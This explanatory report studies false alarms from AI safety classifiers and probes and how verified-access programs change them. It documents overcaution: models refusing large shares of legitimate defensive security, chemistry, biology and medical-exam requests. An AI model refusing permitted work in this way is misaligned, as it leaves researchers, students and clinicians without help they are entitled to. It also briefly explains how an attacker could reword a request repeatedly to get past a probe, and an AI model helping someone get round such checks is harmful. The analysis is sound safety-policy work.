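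*Defensive Refusal Bias* is the most direct study of refusals of defensive work, using requests from a student competition. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of 2,390 requests, or 12.2%, and none of these refusals came from a probe. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

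The real refusal rates may be lower than reported. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, and when three of them labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, where the automatic count had found 50%. Both figures are oddly high for a random sample, given the overall rate of 12.2%. According to their methods, they also compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have shown whether refusals weakened any team's defence, but the paper doesn't report the result.

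### Chemists, biologists and students

In chemistry, how much legitimate help users lose seems to depend heavily on the model. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested models on prompts containing molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the prompts about harmless molecules and nearly all of those about controlled substances. GPT-5.5 separated harmless molecules from well-known controlled ones much better, but did poorly on unfamiliar designer drugs. A chemist using Muse Spark would therefore lose almost all help of this kind, with little or no gain in safety over a model that could tell the two groups apart. The published rates don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by surrounding filters, so they can't be attributed to probes.

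*RefusalBench*, which studies biologists' requests, has the same problem because it counts a response that the provider's filter has removed as a refusal by the model. That makes sense for measuring whether biologists get an answer, but an operator can't tell from the total whether to retrain its model or its probe.

Most documented losses of scientific work are individual cases, such as that of the genomics programmer Rob Patro. Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of chemists or biologists about how often safeguards stop them, how much time they lose, or which projects they abandon.

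The informal test with 120 exam questions suggested that blocks heavily affected students' questions about school biology. Okonkwo and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science and which medical students usually take before most of their clinical training, accounted for 92.3% of the exam questions Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. Someone revising physiology was much more likely to be refused than someone revising patient management. Neither test measured whether anyone learned less, and a textbook can replace a blocked explanation of mitochondria more easily than help with unfamiliar malware.

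### Independent tests of Claude Fable 5

False alarms also harm people who never use the model but rely on outside tests to compare AI systems. In Anthropic's own apps, another model answered flagged test questions, while the API refused them unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that every refusal they recorded was still labelled as Fable 5's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* offers a likely explanation, since they used the API and do not mention turning on a fallback.

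Testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the mixture of models that a customer would receive. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, did both:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall index barely changed, so a buyer who looked only at that would not have known that a scientist using the API could lose more than a third of the expected answers. An overall flag rate has the same weakness. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, published only the mixed score. About 8% of the tasks in its main index had gone to Opus 4.8, and most of those were science questions.

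Leaving out the refused questions also makes the comparison unfair. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 was correct on 96.6% of the licensing questions it answered, compared with 94.3% to 96.0% for the other models. But Fable 5 attempted only 83% of the questions, while the other models attempted nearly all of them. A fair comparison would score every model on the questions that Fable 5 answered.

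### Telling users about an intervention

Most of these problems would be worse if operators intervened silently, as Anthropic first did with requests for help in developing rival language models. That safeguard made Fable 5's answers less effective without notifying the user (Willison, 2026). Anthropic hid it because a visible safeguard has to be robust to attackers' probing before release, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. The company apologised when it made the safeguard visible.

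The original argument has some merit. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has a one-in-ten chance of getting past a probe. After 22 independent attempts, an attacker has a 90% chance of at least one success, and can tell which attempts succeeded because the others were visibly blocked. If the operator secretly weakened the answers instead, the attacker would have to test each one to find out whether it worked. That could take weeks in a laboratory, though it might take only seconds for code.

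Honest users also have difficulty telling when an answer has been deliberately weakened, and they usually have less reason to suspect it. A researcher who gets such an answer may conclude that her idea doesn't work, or build on a mistake. She also can't report a false alarm she doesn't know about, so outsiders have no way to check a claim that false alarms are rare. For medical or security advice, a clear refusal is safer than a secretly weakened answer.

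Users need to be told when a fallback model answers, for the same reason. When OpenAI began rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex traffic, only an early test version of its command-line tool notified users, though OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days. API logs recorded which model had responded, but users had to check them to find out. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard was triggered, which model answered and how to appeal, without revealing the score or the words that raised it.

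### When a large enough harm justifies the cost

The argument for accepting these false alarms is that one missed attack might do more damage than many interruptions. In the earlier comparison of two versions of Google DeepMind's probe, catching one more attack meant stopping about 650 more legitimate requests. If each false alarm wastes 15 minutes of a professional's time, at an assumed $100 an hour, catching that attack costs about $16,000. The expense is worthwhile if the attack has more than about a 1 in 60 million chance of leading to a pandemic with $1 trillion in damage, but not if the attack is a phishing message likely to cost its victims $5,000.

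Anthropic's September report covers actual misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological and cyber cases. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Stricter safeguards on these models, the company's strongest, may have kept attackers away, but attackers may also have had less time to use them or have gone undetected.

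The calculation is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify any number of false alarms. The benefit of an additional block depends on how much it reduces the risk. Refusing to explain mitochondria prevents almost no attacks, so even a trillion-dollar harm gives little reason to do it. The benefit also shrinks if an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model. And a false alarm can contribute to serious harm, for instance by slowing the response to a breach or the development of a vaccine. Valuing users' lost time at an hourly wage leaves out that harm.

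A milder response also lowers the cost of catching the additional attack. If falling back to a weaker model takes one minute of a user's time instead of 15, that cost drops from about $16,000 to about $1,100, provided the weaker model can't give the attacker what he wanted. An operator could therefore refuse requests that resemble work on a pandemic pathogen, where even the weaker model might help too much, and use a visible fallback for the analyst's question about a published flaw. For the nurse's question, where the most likely harm is to one person and a delay could also hurt a patient, logging the alarm and answering with care may be enough.

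## Letting verified professionals through

An operator can respond more mildly to some alarms if it knows who set them off. Under verified access, the operator loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. These checks use evidence from outside the conversation, so the operator can tell apart two people who type the same words.

### What a verified identity changes

The probe's score depends only on the text, so verifying the user doesn't change it. But misuse is rarer among verified analysts, so the same alarm is more likely to be false when one of them triggers it.

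The odds that a flagged request is misuse are the odds before the alarm multiplied by the probe's likelihood ratio. Google DeepMind's selected probe flags 91.4% of short attacks and 6.71% of short hard negatives, a ratio of about 13.6. Suppose 1% of all security requests are misuse, but only 0.01% of those from verified users. If the ratio holds in both cases, the chance that a flagged request is misuse is about 12% overall and about 0.14% for verified users.

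| Senders | Odds before | Odds after an alarm | Chance of misuse after an alarm | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 to 99 | 13.6 to 99 | 12% | 7 |
| Verified users | 1 to 9,999 | 13.6 to 9,999 | 0.14% | 735 |

If an attack is 100 times as bad as an interruption, the operator should block flagged requests from the general public, where catching one attack means 7 false alarms, but let verified users through, where it means 735. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad, the operator should block flagged requests from both groups. Verified identity is therefore a good reason to relax the rules for moderately dangerous requests, but a weak one for requests that could lead to a catastrophe.

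The operator could also give verified users a higher threshold. With a well-calibrated probe, the difference between the two starting odds would justify raising the threshold on the raw sum by ln 101, or about 4.6. If the threshold for ordinary users is 0, a request with a sum of 3 would then raise an alarm for an ordinary user but not for a verified one. Many probes are poorly calibrated, so it is safer to set the threshold for verified users using their own requests.

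Both assumptions about verified users could be wrong. To lower the share of misuse from 1% to 0.01%, the check has to admit legitimate users at about 100 times the rate of harmful ones. If half of the legitimate users enrol, it can admit no more than about 0.5% of the harmful ones. The factor of 13.6 may also be too high for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, because their work looks like an attack. If the probe flagged 60% of their allowed requests, the factor would be 1.5, and an alarm would be very weak evidence that the sender meant harm.

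### Four classes of security request

An operator has to sort requests by danger before deciding what verification should unlock. Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which include a probe, to distinguish four classes. It published these classes after restoring the model in the summer of 2026.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
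| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a penetration test | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Analysing logs after a break-in | Allow, though the safety margin may still catch some |

Anthropic also monitors use offline, as a further layer behind the classifiers.

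Identity matters most in the high-risk class, where Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The analyst's question about why a published flaw is exploitable probably belongs to the benign class, which includes questions about historical vulnerabilities. If she asks for a working exploit, her request moves into the high-risk class, although her purpose may be the same.

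The prohibited class also includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network, but it blocks requests for help with these tasks because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do.

Searches for vulnerabilities are hard to classify from the request alone. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find only those flaws that other widely available models can also find. A request to review a large program could fall on either side of this boundary, depending on how well hidden the program's flaws are. The boundary also moves whenever a rival's model improves, so Anthropic's training examples for the probe can go out of date.

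### Anthropic's access tiers for security work

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three. The program covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations | Organisations |
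| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | The same, plus proof of professional testing, background checks and tighter control of devices and networks | An in-depth review with the US government, and proof that Red Team Access is not enough |
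| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays | None |

An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show one credential, such as accreditation by CREST, an industry body for security testers. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work.

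All tiers forbid mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with a stated malicious intent. This list is much shorter than the prohibited class for Fable 5. For example, it omits evading detection, which professional attack teams often need to practise. The omission doesn't make evasion allowed, because Anthropic's general usage policy still applies. Approval has no effect on the biology safeguards, so a security analyst at a vaccine laboratory could still trigger them.

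The lowest tier partly compensates for false alarms. Anthropic lists malware analysis and incident response as benign for Fable 5, so the classifiers weren't supposed to block them. The tiers cover other models, whose rules may differ, but a defender who applies because Claude keeps interrupting this kind of work may mainly want relief from errors and the safety margin.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on allowed work. Some blocks are administrative. On most products an administrator has to turn on the access, and an API customer that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Other blocks are false alarms, including some that would be correct for a user without approval. For example, an alarm on a request for an exploit is correct under the policy if an ordinary user makes the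 request, but it is an error if the user is a penetration tester with Red Team Access, because Anthropic has decided to allow her request.

An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for each tier. Anthropic's page doesn't give these rates, the number of approvals or the share of applicants rejected. It also doesn't specify whether approval changes the probe's threshold, the second classifier or both.

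Approval normally covers only security work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week, and its staff must review whatever the client receives. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

### OpenAI's access for security work

OpenAI began its equivalent in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The levels below come from the June version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. They may have changed, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

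| Level | Intended work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Most defence, including code review, malware analysis and testing whether a patch works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and attack exercises, with stronger verification and account controls |

Individuals and organisations can both apply. OpenAI may ask about their security skills, the work they plan and the workspace they will use. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which might favour a large firm over an equally honest beginner. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

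Users must own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them, and they can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's scheme may cover research into evading detection, which Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 for everyone. Approved users can still receive safety messages, and OpenAI asks them to report blocks on clearly defensive work with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. These reports could supply hard negatives for retraining, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many it receives or how many of the reported blocks were mistakes.

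### Access for biologists, chemists and clinicians

Biology has separate schemes, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. As in the cyber program, the listed models don't include Fable 5, whose biology filter still blocked professional research after the August update.

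OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model for biology, drug discovery and medicinal chemistry. When it launched in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. These customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users.

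OpenAI then widened access in steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a biodefence programme in which OpenAI pays for the model, open to academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller teams. On 11 September, OpenAI made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* invited university laboratories to apply for sponsored access. Successful laboratories get up to 30 seats for up to 12 months, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026).

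Approval doesn't replace OpenAI's other protections, so a chemist in an approved laboratory could still set off a false alarm. The safeguards entry in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access alongside system safeguards and specific protections for biology and chemistry.

These schemes serve security teams and research laboratories, so they don't cover hospital wards. In August, Anthropic helped clinicians by loosening Fable 5's biology filter for everyone, without asking them to prove their profession. This suits a nurse with an urgent question better than an application that takes two days, provided the filter classifies her question as clinical rather than toxicology.

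A hospital could solve the timing problem by enrolling in advance and confirming its staff's professional registration. The operator would then have a reason to relax the rules for questions about overdoses or controlled drugs. Verification would help less here than for exploit development if very few people who ask about toxic doses mean harm. A stolen hospital account could also give a poisoner more detailed answers than the public gets.

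### People who can't get verified

Verification can make things worse for users who don't have it. Suppose again that half of the legitimate users enrol, but only 0.5% of the harmful ones do. Among everyone else, the share of misuse rises from 1% to 2%, and the chance that an alarm is correct rises from 12% to 21%. If nine in ten legitimate users enrol, that chance rises to 58%. A student who can't enrol would look more suspicious even though his request is the same, and an operator might respond by tightening the rules for unverified users.

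Anthropic's lowest tier admits independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, provided they have a paid plan and government-issued photo ID. But individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a one-person testing business without a recognised credential would fail the requirement for two certified testers.

Universities can apply as organisations, but this may not help a class on exploit development. Red Team Access is meant for organisations whose testers do offensive work professionally. It admits only the team named in the application and requires background checks. OpenAI's academic plan is for laboratories, so the chemistry student revising for a toxicology exam can't easily use it. A narrower safety margin on textbook questions would help students more than a verification scheme.

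People in countries that a company doesn't serve can't enrol legitimately. The company may exclude them to comply with the law, or because it can't reliably check institutions there. Exclusion can also harm security by pushing researchers towards resold or shared accounts like those in Anthropic's biology cases.

An operator can limit the damage by keeping the rules for unverified users at least as permissive as before. It could also offer them supervised access, for example by letting a university vouch for students who work on isolated practice systems.

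### Stolen accounts and dishonest professionals

A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. Suppose verified users, the group the operator trusts most, send a million requests a month, of which 100 are misuse. A thief then takes over one account and uses an automated agent to send 1,000 harmful requests. Misuse rises elevenfold, from 0.01% of the group's requests to 0.11%, and the chance that an alarm is correct rises from 0.14% to 1.5%.

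Anthropic's security rules for Defense Access require customers to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require a login method that resists phishing. The higher tiers already require one, and their users must work on devices that the organisation controls.

Repeated alarms can expose a stolen account even if a single alarm means little. Suppose one verified account in 10,000 is being misused, and each alarm multiplies the odds of misuse by 13.6. If three requests in a row from the same account raise alarms, the odds become 13.6³ to 9,999, or a 20% chance of misuse. The real chance could be much lower, because an honest analyst's alarms also cluster during a breach, so a human should review the account before anyone suspends it.

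OpenAI also gives its customers a financial reason to protect their accounts. Under its terms for organisations, the customer must pay for third parties' losses if someone uses its approved credentials in violation of the agreement, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this are exempt. A small security firm may decide the risk is too great. Any payment also comes after the damage, and may cover little of it if the customer can't afford more.

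A real professional can misuse their own access, and better passwords can't prevent that. Identity checks establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. In Anthropic's biology cases, the intent of the working scientists stayed unclear even after an investigation. This is a reason to grant access for a particular kind of work instead of lifting every restriction for anyone with the right job title. Anthropic's tiers do this to some extent, and the company advises customers to give each team only the tier it needs.

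### Privacy and the power to decide

Applicants for verified access give up some privacy. An individual who applies to Anthropic's cyber program has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also retains data from everyone in the program by default and requires that human reviewers be able to see the requests its automated systems flag. A security firm's requests may include a client's source code or details of an unpatched flaw, which could do serious damage if leaked.

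Retention is useful because an operator can't investigate a stolen account without a record of its use. Anthropic lets organisations use the program without data retention for internal work if they already have an exemption for its most capable models. It is also developing a system that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. An independent researcher is unlikely to qualify for either option. OpenAI treats deletion as a separate arrangement from trusted access.

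Verifying every user would reduce privacy far more than verifying only those who need restricted help. Under both companies' schemes, ordinary users can still ask for help with secure programming or known vulnerabilities without proving that they work in security.

A harder objection is that a private company decides who counts as a professional. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's page on the program doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government takes part in the review for Specialized Access, which may worry a power company outside the US whose testers would have to describe their plans.

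The company may also have a commercial interest in the applicants' field. Anthropic announced in June that it would start its own drug programmes, and it runs a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A biotechnology firm that applies for access may therefore be asking a potential competitor for permission. Anthropic says that it wants to work in areas that traditional drug companies find unattractive, and that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. The potential conflict doesn't prove that Anthropic treats applicants unfairly, but outsiders would need to see approval rates and reasons for rejection to check whether it does.

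Giving everyone the same access is still a choice about whose work to block, so the operator can't avoid the decision. It can rely more on outside bodies, as Anthropic does when it accepts CREST accreditation, or as a hospital scheme could with nursing registers. That would reduce the operator's discretion, but it would also make access harder for independent researchers, who often have no such body to vouch for them.
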